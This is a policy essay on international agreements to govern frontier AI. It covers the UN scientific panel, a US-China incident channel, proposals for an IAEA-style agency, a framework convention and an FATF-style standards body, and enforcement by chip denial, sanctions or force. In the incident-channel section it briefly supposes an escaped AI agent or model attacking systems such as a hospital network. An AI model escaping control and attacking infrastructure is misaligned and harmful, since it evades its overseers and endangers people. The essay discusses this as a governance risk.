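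The call's mild wording probably made it easier to gather 20 countries, but it also makes their signatures weak evidence of what they would accept in a treaty. The Council of Europe's convention is a rough test of their willingness to be bound. Canada, Iceland, Moldova and Norway all backed the call and had signed the convention, but none had ratified it by late October. Because three of the four are Council of Europe members, ratification by all four and the EU would be exactly enough to bring the convention into force. Parliaments take time to ratify treaties, and a human rights treaty is a poor substitute for frontier regulation, but these four governments and the EU could create binding international law on AI without the United States or China.

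The signatories have some influence over frontier AI. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the EU can exclude models from its market. If the signatories used this influence together, host states would have a reason to listen to them. Nothing in the call indicates that they will do so, though Singapore has since proposed a UN framework convention.

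### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

The call wants to build on "existing international mechanisms", which include two that the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits but do not tell governments what to do. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments and others, with the first two planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Both deal only with non-military AI. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries, including China, voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The panel published its first thematic brief on the day of the call (Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026)). WAM's *Guterres welcomes global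 call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the brief covered AI safety and the loss of human control, and that the UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, encouraged frontier developers to engage with the panel. The panel has no power to demand a company's test results, but it could give governments a common account of the dangers, which might matter a good deal if they disagree about whether there is a dilemma to solve.

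### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

The agreement between the United States and China is the only one of the three arrangements that includes both main host states, and it is the vaguest. At the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a meeting by November, and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the name does not mean that the talks are only about systems far more capable than people.

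ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the AI channel in separate statements. China's one-page statement gave few details, but also said that the two countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Neither government's statement included a promise to limit what developers build, a way to check the other side's actions, or a consequence for not reporting an incident. Berkowitz adds that it was unclear what each government would have to report.

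The Cold War offers a model for filling that gap. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963. A separate 1971 agreement required each to notify the other at once of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk nuclear war, and to give advance notice of certain missile launches. The two governments thus knew in advance what they had to report. An AI version could cover the theft of a frontier model, or an escaped agent attacking systems in the other country.

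A channel is also only useful if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers and China declined. An AI agent can do a lot of damage in the hours officials might take to decide whether to answer. If both governments used the channel promptly, though, it could prevent a dangerous mistake. If an escaped American model attacked a Chinese hospital network, the attack would look much like a deliberate American operation, and an early warning from Washington might be the only quick way to tell the difference.

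### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. VOA reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a television interview that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement after the talks included this understanding.

An unwritten agreement can bind states under international law, but without an agreed text nobody can say what this one requires. A human could take part by approving every strike, approving a list of targets drawn up by software, or merely switching a system on. Xi had made a narrower commitment in November 2024, when he and Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment did appear in the White House's written account.

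Compliance would be extremely hard to check even with a precise text, because an inspector who counted the people in a command centre still could not tell whether they were thinking for themselves. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces have tried to use AI to make decisions faster. He supports the understanding but worries that, without clear limits, commanders under pressure would come to rely on whatever the machine recommended. An officer with ten seconds to approve each recommendation would satisfy a rule about human involvement while adding very little judgement.

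Both governments may well keep to the understanding anyway, since neither wants its own software to start a war. That also makes the understanding easy to accept, so it is weak evidence of whether either government would accept a rule that required it to give something up.

### Two different refusals to slow down

The Trump administration openly rejects international limits on AI. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that AI was "almost completely good", though it had some bad elements and needed monitoring. He seems to want that monitoring done domestically. His position is compatible with a dialogue that leaves every decision to the two governments, but not with a treaty that has its own inspectors.

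China's government speaks more favourably of global rules. Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, and in 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. China also wants to keep building AI, and a plan its State Council published in August 2025 aims for more than 90 per cent take-up of AI devices and agents by 2030. China gives up little by supporting the UN as long as UN bodies cannot restrict anyone. It did not join the September call, even though the call asked governments only to coordinate and explore.

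The American and Chinese governments would also disagree about what kind of limit was fair. If both froze the abilities of their best models, American developers would keep their lead. A cap on training compute would help Chinese developers catch up, because American developers have far more computing power and would reach the cap first. China might accept such a cap, but the United States would probably refuse it. The Baruch Plan failed over a similar dispute between the United States, which had nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union, which did not yet have them.

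### The prospects for a binding agreement

The case for a binding treaty requires limits that a host state would gain by breaking, and none of the three arrangements contains one. The United States and China have promised each other little more than talks. Given this record, a treaty that made both powers slow down or cap their AI training looks very unlikely in the next few years.

Cold War history gives some reason to think the present position could change. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a binding ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water less than seven weeks after they agreed on the hotline. Talks on testing had begun in 1958, so the hotline did not produce the ban, but the sequence shows that two rivals with hardly any agreements can reach a serious one quickly. Each could detect the other's atmospheric tests from a distance, and both could go on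 testing underground, which made the ban easier to agree on.

A first binding agreement between the United States and China would probably have to be similarly narrow. The best candidate is a duty to report specified AI incidents. Each side would face some embarrassment but would gain warnings it could not easily get elsewhere. A government might still hide an incident that exposed a secret programme, but it would run some risk in doing so, because many incidents would come to light anyway, as OpenAI's intrusions did. A joint ban on using AI to help other states or groups make biological weapons might also suit both powers, since neither benefits if terrorists obtain them.

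Even a narrow treaty could stall after signature. The United States and China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but neither has ratified it, and the US Senate rejected it in 1999. The treaty cannot come into force until both do. An agreement that took effect when the two presidents signed it would avoid that delay, but a later American president could abandon it as easily as Trump abandoned the nuclear deal with Iran.

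## Three designs for an international AI agreement

A US-China agreement on incident reports or biological weapons would leave open who sets safety rules for frontier models in general, who checks that states follow them, and what happens when a state breaks them. Most proposals follow one of three existing designs: an inspection agency like the IAEA, a framework convention like the one on climate change, or a standards body like the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), through which governments coordinate against money laundering.

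| | Inspection agency | Framework convention | Standards body |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it requires** | Safety rules or a cap on training, depending on the version | General principles, with detailed duties in later protocols | Minimum national laws on AI safety |
| **Of whom** | Host states, and through them developers and chip owners | Every state that joins | Governments and their regulators |
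| **Who checks** | International or rival inspectors | Usually the states themselves, at first | Reviewers from other states, with reports from computing companies |
| **Enforcement** | Loss of chips, sanctions, and in one draft military force | Mostly publicity, unless a protocol adds more | Public lists and restrictions on trade |
| **Possible start** | Years, perhaps decades | About two years for the principles, longer for any limits | Months |
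| **Without the United States or China** | Loses most of its value | Can go ahead, but leaves out most frontier models | Can go ahead, and may put pressure on them through trade |

Governments could combine these models, and Hatz notes that AI governance may become a set of overlapping institutions. Rival institutions may also emerge. The Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) reports that 29 countries founded a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2026 without the United States.

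### The idea of an IAEA for AI

In spring 2023, OpenAI founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts" (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). OpenAI thought such a body could restrict the release of models, check compliance with safety standards and track the use of computing power. In June, according to TRT World, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only the UN's member states could create one.

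The agency OpenAI proposed would have been stronger than the IAEA, which cannot stop a state from opening a reactor. Later proposals asked for less. In September 2026, President Stubb of Finland and Norway's prime minister called on UN members only to explore a new institution. The number of countries backing their call has grown from 20 at the launch to more than 30, according to Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*.

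In July 2026 Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told the Russian news agency RIA Novosti that he was no great supporter of what some people call AI governance. He thought it almost impossible to grasp what was happening in Russia, China and the United States, and asked how anyone could put it all in one bag and pretend to manage it. RIA Novosti reported in its headline that he opposed global control of AI, which slightly overstates what he said. He also wanted a practical approach with some common criteria and minimum guarantees from the leading companies, and would work with those companies as the IAEA works with Russia's Rosatom.

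Grossi's doubts are persuasive for an agency that would try to oversee every use of AI, but less so for one that would count large groups of chips. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that frontier development can be limited in ways outsiders can verify and audit. Rosatom is also an awkward example because the Russian state owns it, whereas a private AI company that cooperated without its government's backing could stop at any time.

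### A chip agreement in place of the NPT

The IAEA gets much of its access from the NPT, which obliges most states to accept inspectors and restricts nuclear supplies to those that do not. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an AI version of both, as part of a set of four institutions:

- **National regulation.** Developers of the largest models tell their governments before training starts. In time they might need permission to train a model and again to release it.
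- **An International AI Agency.** It checks whether each state's regulation meets a common standard, and later tries out audits of data centres. This is the "IAEA for AI".
- **A Secure Chips Agreement.** Its members refuse to sell the most advanced chips to any state whose regulation the agency has not certified. This is the "NPT for AI".
- **A joint project.** The United States, its allies and their companies carry out frontier training together in secure facilities.

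The chip agreement would give the agency its power, because states that wanted chips would have to let the agency check their regulators. Belfield points out that AI's supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

The plan depends on frontier training continuing to need huge numbers of chips. Belfield expected that by 2030 a single run might use 2 × 10^29 operations, tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips and 5 gigawatts of power. He accepts that his institutions would make much less sense if better algorithms sharply reduced the computing needed. The largest runs may well keep growing, but if efficiency improves about sixfold a year, a state without certification could soon match an older frontier model with the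 chips it already had.

Belfield's proposal would also put little pressure on the two main host states. The United States would have little reason to fear losing access to chips that its own companies design. China would face an embargo and a rival project run by America's allies before anyone offered it terms, because Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries to the last phase of the joint project. Chinese leaders would probably see this as an attempt to keep China behind, and spend more on making their own chips.

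Belfield thinks building the whole system, starting from the national AI safety institutes that already test models, could take years or decades. Those institutes were a more promising starting point in 2024, before the American one stopped publishing its research.

### A draft treaty against superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone if developers built it with anything like today's methods, has drafted a much stricter agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would stop the development of more capable general AI, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will does not exist, and suggest starting with confidence-building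 and transparency measures.

The draft sets limits by training compute:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 operations | American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve it in writing |
| Above 10^24 operations | Banned |
| More than 10^23 operations of further training on an existing model | Banned |

These limits are very low. Belfield puts the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at 2 × 10^25 operations, 20 times the ban's threshold. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

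Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would apply to many university laboratories and ordinary companies. This threshold makes sense if the aim is to make secret training too slow to be useful. At 40 per cent of their top speed, 16 H100s do about 6.3 × 10^15 useful operations a second. They would need 18 days for a run of 10^22 operations, but five years for one of 10^24.

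That protection would weaken as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues assume that the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. After two years at that rate, the same 16 chips could match the five-year run in less than seven months, or in 51 days at the sixfold rate. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general AI more capable or cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations.

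Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but see no alternative, and given their assumptions they are probably right. The research restrictions are also the hardest part of the draft to verify. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for intelligence services to track. But they concede that a project on a new approach to AI might need only a few people and ordinary hardware. Restricting research would also give governments a reason to watch scientists who had done nothing wrong. They respond that a race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule, because it could leave a handful of people in control of the technology.

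### Who could block an inspection

An Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. The Council could add other members, but it would make all decisions by consensus, including any decision to order a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site. The host state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours.

As written, the AI draft would let the United States veto an inspection in Nevada and China veto one in Xinjiang. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council's members vote to stop it. The AI draft gives American and Chinese inspectors regular access to declared training runs, so the veto would matter most when one government suspected the other of hiding a data centre, which is when an inspection would be most valuable.

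Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by relying on the two countries' intelligence agencies. The treaty's technical body would pass everything it learned to both governments, and neither could interfere with the other's satellites. Whistleblowers could ask for asylum. These measures might expose a large hidden site, but the Council could not formally find its owner in breach unless the owner agreed.

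The draft cannot work if either the United States or China stays out. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, or less by some newer measures. If both countries paused but nobody restrained the rest of the world, they expect others would probably catch up in a couple of years. They think nearly all other states would join once the two powers had, either to gain security and access to AI infrastructure or to avoid sanctions. That seems plausible for most countries, but less so for a nuclear-armed state such as Russia.

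### Singapore's framework convention

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested a gentler design in a UN speech in September 2026, saying governments should consider a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". Garekar reports that Balakrishnan thought it was too late to call for a halt, given the superpowers' rivalry and the money at stake. He wanted rigorous testing before release, limits on what autonomous systems may do and ways to intervene when they go wrong. He also suggested that an international institution might set common technical standards, and mentioned the International Telecommunication Union and the IAEA. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, called for a common legal framework at the same meeting.

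A framework convention leaves detailed duties to later protocols, so states can join before agreeing on the difficult parts and can refuse protocols they dislike. The Council of Europe's AI treaty is also called a framework convention, but it deals mainly with human rights, whereas Balakrishnan had in mind a safety agreement for every UN member.

The climate treaties are the best-known example.

| Agreement | Adopted | In force | Limits on emissions |
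|---|---|---|---|
| UN Framework Convention on Climate Change | 1992 | 1994 | A general aim, with no binding targets |
| Kyoto Protocol | 1997 | 2005 | Binding targets for richer countries |
| Paris Agreement | 2015 | 2016 | Each country chooses its own target and must report on progress |

The UN climate convention came into force in under two years, and almost every country has now joined it. It gave governments a common way to count emissions and a yearly meeting to negotiate over them. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, the UN's environment programme expected the world to warm by 3 to 3.5 °C by 2100. Ten years later it expected about 2.8 °C under existing policies. Cheaper solar panels and batteries explain some of that improvement, and it is hard to say how much the treaties contributed.

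Binding limits on emissions have a poor record. The first targets, set by the Kyoto Protocol, came into force 13 years after the climate convention was adopted. The United States never ratified the protocol. Canada ratified it, missed its target by a wide margin and announced in 2011 that it was leaving, without penalty. The world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60 per cent higher than in 1990. A 13-year wait would be far worse for AI, because large language models have existed for less time than that.

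Some framework conventions lead to limits more quickly. Governments adopted the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer in March 1985, which set no limits on any chemical, and agreed the Montreal Protocol's limits two and a half years later. A few companies made most of the chemicals, and AI also has few leading producers. But AI has no cheap substitutes like those that made the ozone limits easier to accept.

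The ozone treaty also lets its members tighten limits without a new ratification, which the climate treaties do not. If members cannot reach consensus, a large majority can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the change binds every member. The climate convention's members never agreed on voting rules for major decisions, so a few countries can hold up the rest. An AI protocol with a compute threshold would need a procedure like the ozone treaty's, because the threshold would have to keep falling.

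A convention could start without the United States, and may have to. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the country to withdraw even from the climate convention, which sets no emissions targets. China would find it easier to join, since it supports UN bodies that cannot restrict it. But negotiators might spend years on a text weak enough for everybody to accept, and governments might then cite it as a reason not to do more.

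### Trager's standards body

Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at the University of Oxford, also sees little hope of a binding US-China treaty at present. In *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December, Trager (2026) proposes a body that governments could create within months. It would set AI safety standards, which member states would write into their own laws, and certify the states that met them. Members would trade AI technology only with certified states.

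The standards might ban models that pose serious biological risks, require outside safety tests, and allow AI systems to develop their successors only under strict supervision. The body would mainly review laws, which are public, and would send no inspectors into companies. For example, a reviewer can check American statutes and executive orders to see whether the United States requires developers to report incidents.

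Trager, Harack and colleagues set out an earlier version in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). It would leave contact with developers to national regulators, partly because host states would not want foreigners near their companies' secrets. They thought governments could agree on the organisation's structure within six months of a summit, and that a small group might start before the rest. Poorer states could ask the organisation to monitor companies on their behalf.

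The International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Maritime Organization also assess states, but Trager pays most attention to the FATF. The leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration, which no parliament had to ratify. The FATF has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 countries and territories have promised to follow its standards. It adopted new rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001.

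The FATF enforces its standards through banks:

1. It publishes 40 recommendations, such as making banks check who their customers are.
2. Officials from other countries review a state's laws and how well they work.
3. A state with serious weaknesses goes on the "grey list" and agrees to a plan for fixing them. The worst cases go on a blacklist.
4. Members must make their banks take extra care over business with blacklisted states.
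5. A bank that gets this wrong may face enormous fines or lose access to dollar payments, so many banks simply avoid listed countries.

RUSI's *FATF Has Declared War on Fraud* notes that grey-listing can deter investors and make cross-border banking more expensive. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that it reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. The FATF's standards are not legally binding, but few governments can ignore a loss of that size.

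### Do the lists reduce money laundering?

The lists lead countries to change their laws. Julia Morse, a political scientist, found that listed countries were more likely to make terrorist financing a crime in the way the FATF wanted. By the FATF's own count in 2022, 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36 per cent in 2012.

The evidence on crime is much weaker. The same FATF report found that 97 per cent of the countries it had assessed scored low or moderate on getting banks and other businesses to prevent money laundering. Business Standard's *Global governance gap* (2026) also describes countries applying the standards with "varying levels of effectiveness". In 2011 the UN's drugs and crime office estimated that governments seized less than 1 per cent of the money that criminals laundered, and probably about 0.2 per cent, though that figure is old and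 rough. Criminals might launder much more without the rules, but nobody has shown convincingly that the FATF has reduced the total.

Under international standards, firms that set up companies for customers should identify those customers. To test whether they do, the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants and sent more than 7,000 emails to such firms in over 180 countries, asking for help in setting up a company whose owner would be hard to trace. In nearly half of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 per cent it asked for none at all. Firms in rich countries did worse than firms in tax havens, which had been under more pressure from the lists.

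The United States shows how a powerful country can evade the system. In 2016 the FATF rated it non-compliant with the standard on identifying who owns companies, but never put it on any of its lists. Congress passed a law in 2021 to fix the problem, but the Treasury exempted American companies from it in March 2025.

An AI standards body could go wrong in the same way. A government might pass a good law on safety testing but give the regulator only ten staff, and a reviewer who read only the law would certify that government. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) notes that some existing bodies also check whether states enforce their rules. An AI body would have to do this from the start, which would be difficult without access to companies' internal information. AI companies that helped write the standards might also keep them weak. After company executives offered the G7 a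 common framework in June, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended bringing in governments and civil society.

To help regulators see inside companies, Trager proposes that businesses renting out computing power look for suspicious activity on their machines and report it, as banks report suspicious payments. This would help with developers that rent their chips. But Ansari points out that no intermediary is involved when a company does its computing on its own premises. Google, for instance, trains its models in its own data centres, so it would have to report on itself.

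Actualno's *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*, a Bulgarian summary of the essay, sets out the limits that Trager admits. Without chip tracking and site visits, his proposed body could not provide as much assurance as nuclear inspections or stop a secret government programme. He sees it as preparation for stricter measures, including a worldwide register of computing power. His case for creating it first is good, because a body that only reviews laws needs no new technology and can start with whichever countries join.

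Trager would give the United States and China permanent seats in a core group that decides by consensus. He says they would have to follow the same rules as everybody else, but consensus makes this hard to guarantee, since neither would vote to blacklist itself. The FATF has had a similar problem with Russia. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023, but Ukraine's attempts to get Russia blacklisted failed because its members could not agree.

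Trager thinks the body would still be worthwhile if the two powers stayed out, because their companies would want to sell in Europe, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf, and would need supplies from some of the same places. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr make a similar suggestion in an article summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). They want countries such as India, Japan and Brazil to open their combined markets only to companies that accept independent audits and pre-release safety tests.

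### Denying chips

All three designs would eventually need a way to respond to a state that broke the rules. Cutting off its supply of chips would directly hinder its AI development, and several countries could take part. The Netherlands could withhold the machines that print chips, Germany the optics, South Korea the memory, and Japan and Taiwan the materials. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes a cap on how many advanced chips anybody may make. A cap would be easier to enforce than a rule about who may buy them, but it would raise prices for hospitals and weather forecasters as well as for AI developers.

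A state under embargo would keep the chips it already had. Suppose it has 10,000 H100s when its supply stops. At 40 per cent of top speed, they can complete a training run of about 3 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. If training methods become six times as efficient over the next year, the same chips can then produce, in another 90 days, a model that would have needed nearly 2 × 10^26 operations a year earlier. The state would fall behind competitors that were still buying chips, but its own models would keep improving.

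Each embargo also encourages the target to build its own chip industry, after which the threat loses its force. Most countries would need a very long time to do this, but China has already started, and the United States controls much of the supply chain itself. Denying chips is therefore a strong threat against a medium-sized country that wants to host a reckless developer, but a weak one against China or the United States, which host nearly all of them now.

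### Closing markets

Trade restrictions often fail because each country hopes that others will bear the cost. To reverse this incentive, Trager and colleagues suggest certifying a state only if it passes a law restricting AI trade with uncertified states. A state that kept trading with them would lose its certification and its access to the other members' markets. It could avoid these penalties only if the other members chose not to enforce the rules against it.

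This works only while each member values the club more than trade with countries outside it. Trager and colleagues would let members ban imports whose supply chains included AI from uncertified states. If the United States refused to join, that ban, read literally, could cover most American software and many products designed with it. Japan or Germany would probably leave the club rather than give these up. A narrower rule covering only the largest models and the cloud services that run them would be more believable.

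The FATF does not face this difficulty, because the United States supports it. Banks fear its lists largely because American officials can fine them or cut them off from the dollar. No country has similar leverage over the United States in AI. The EU's market and the Dutch chipmaking machines come closest, but Washington could retaliate against the use of either by imposing tariffs or withholding American models.

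Like the AI Act, closed markets would do little about free downloads, although a member state could still stop its own companies from using them. A safety rule that keeps out foreign products can easily become a way to protect local ones, so excluded states would probably challenge it at the World Trade Organization.

### Sanctions

Wider sanctions, such as asset freezes and trade bans, can hurt even a state that has no AI industry. Their success rate is disputed. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott studied 115 cases between 1914 and 1990 and judged that sanctions had at least partly succeeded in 40 of them, or about a third. Robert Pape reviewed those 40 cases in 1997 and accepted only five as successes. He argued that in the others, force had decided the outcome or the target had never given in. Both counts may understate the effect of threats, since they leave out governments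 that back down early.

Sanctions usually work slowly, if at all, while a training run takes months, so they would be more useful for making a government shut down a programme that others had found early than for stopping a run already under way. They are also weaker when a large economy refuses to take part, as China has with the sanctions on Iran.

### Force

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft goes furthest. If a state has credible evidence that anybody is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement, it may take "Protective Actions", which include sabotage by hacking, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The state may take these only as a last resort, and must keep them proportionate, explain them publicly and stop once the danger has passed. Members promise not to retaliate.

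The draft makes force too easy to justify. It presumes that any unauthorised development above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. A run of just over 10^24 operations takes about 700,000 hours of H100 time, which would cost less than $2 million at $2.50 an hour. A small company could afford that, and a foreign state would then have a legal argument for bombing the data centre where the run took place. That state would not need the Council's approval beforehand, and if it sat on the Council, it could block any finding against itself afterwards.

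International law may not allow preventive strikes. The UN Charter permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers disagree about how far a state may act in advance. When Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981 and said it was preventing a nuclear attack, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike. A treaty's members can agree not to object to strikes on each other, but they cannot waive the rights of a state that never joined.

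Destroying a data centre would stop a training run, and it might cause a longer delay than attacking a uranium stockpile, because new chips take a long time to get. It would not destroy weights copied elsewhere. It could also make the targeted country more secretive. Iraq began its hidden enrichment work after the 1981 attack, and Iran shut out inspectors after the 2025 attacks. Sabotage by hacking kills fewer people, but the malware can spread. Stuxnet, the malicious program that wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, also infected tens of thousands of unrelated computers.

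Any such attack on the United States or China would risk nuclear war. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence would threaten everyone's survival, including the attacker's, so a state that believed this might strike whether or not a treaty allowed it. If so, rules that made it show its evidence and try other measures first would be better than none. But a government that did not share the belief would see only an attack on its territory, and would probably break its promise not to retaliate almost immediately.
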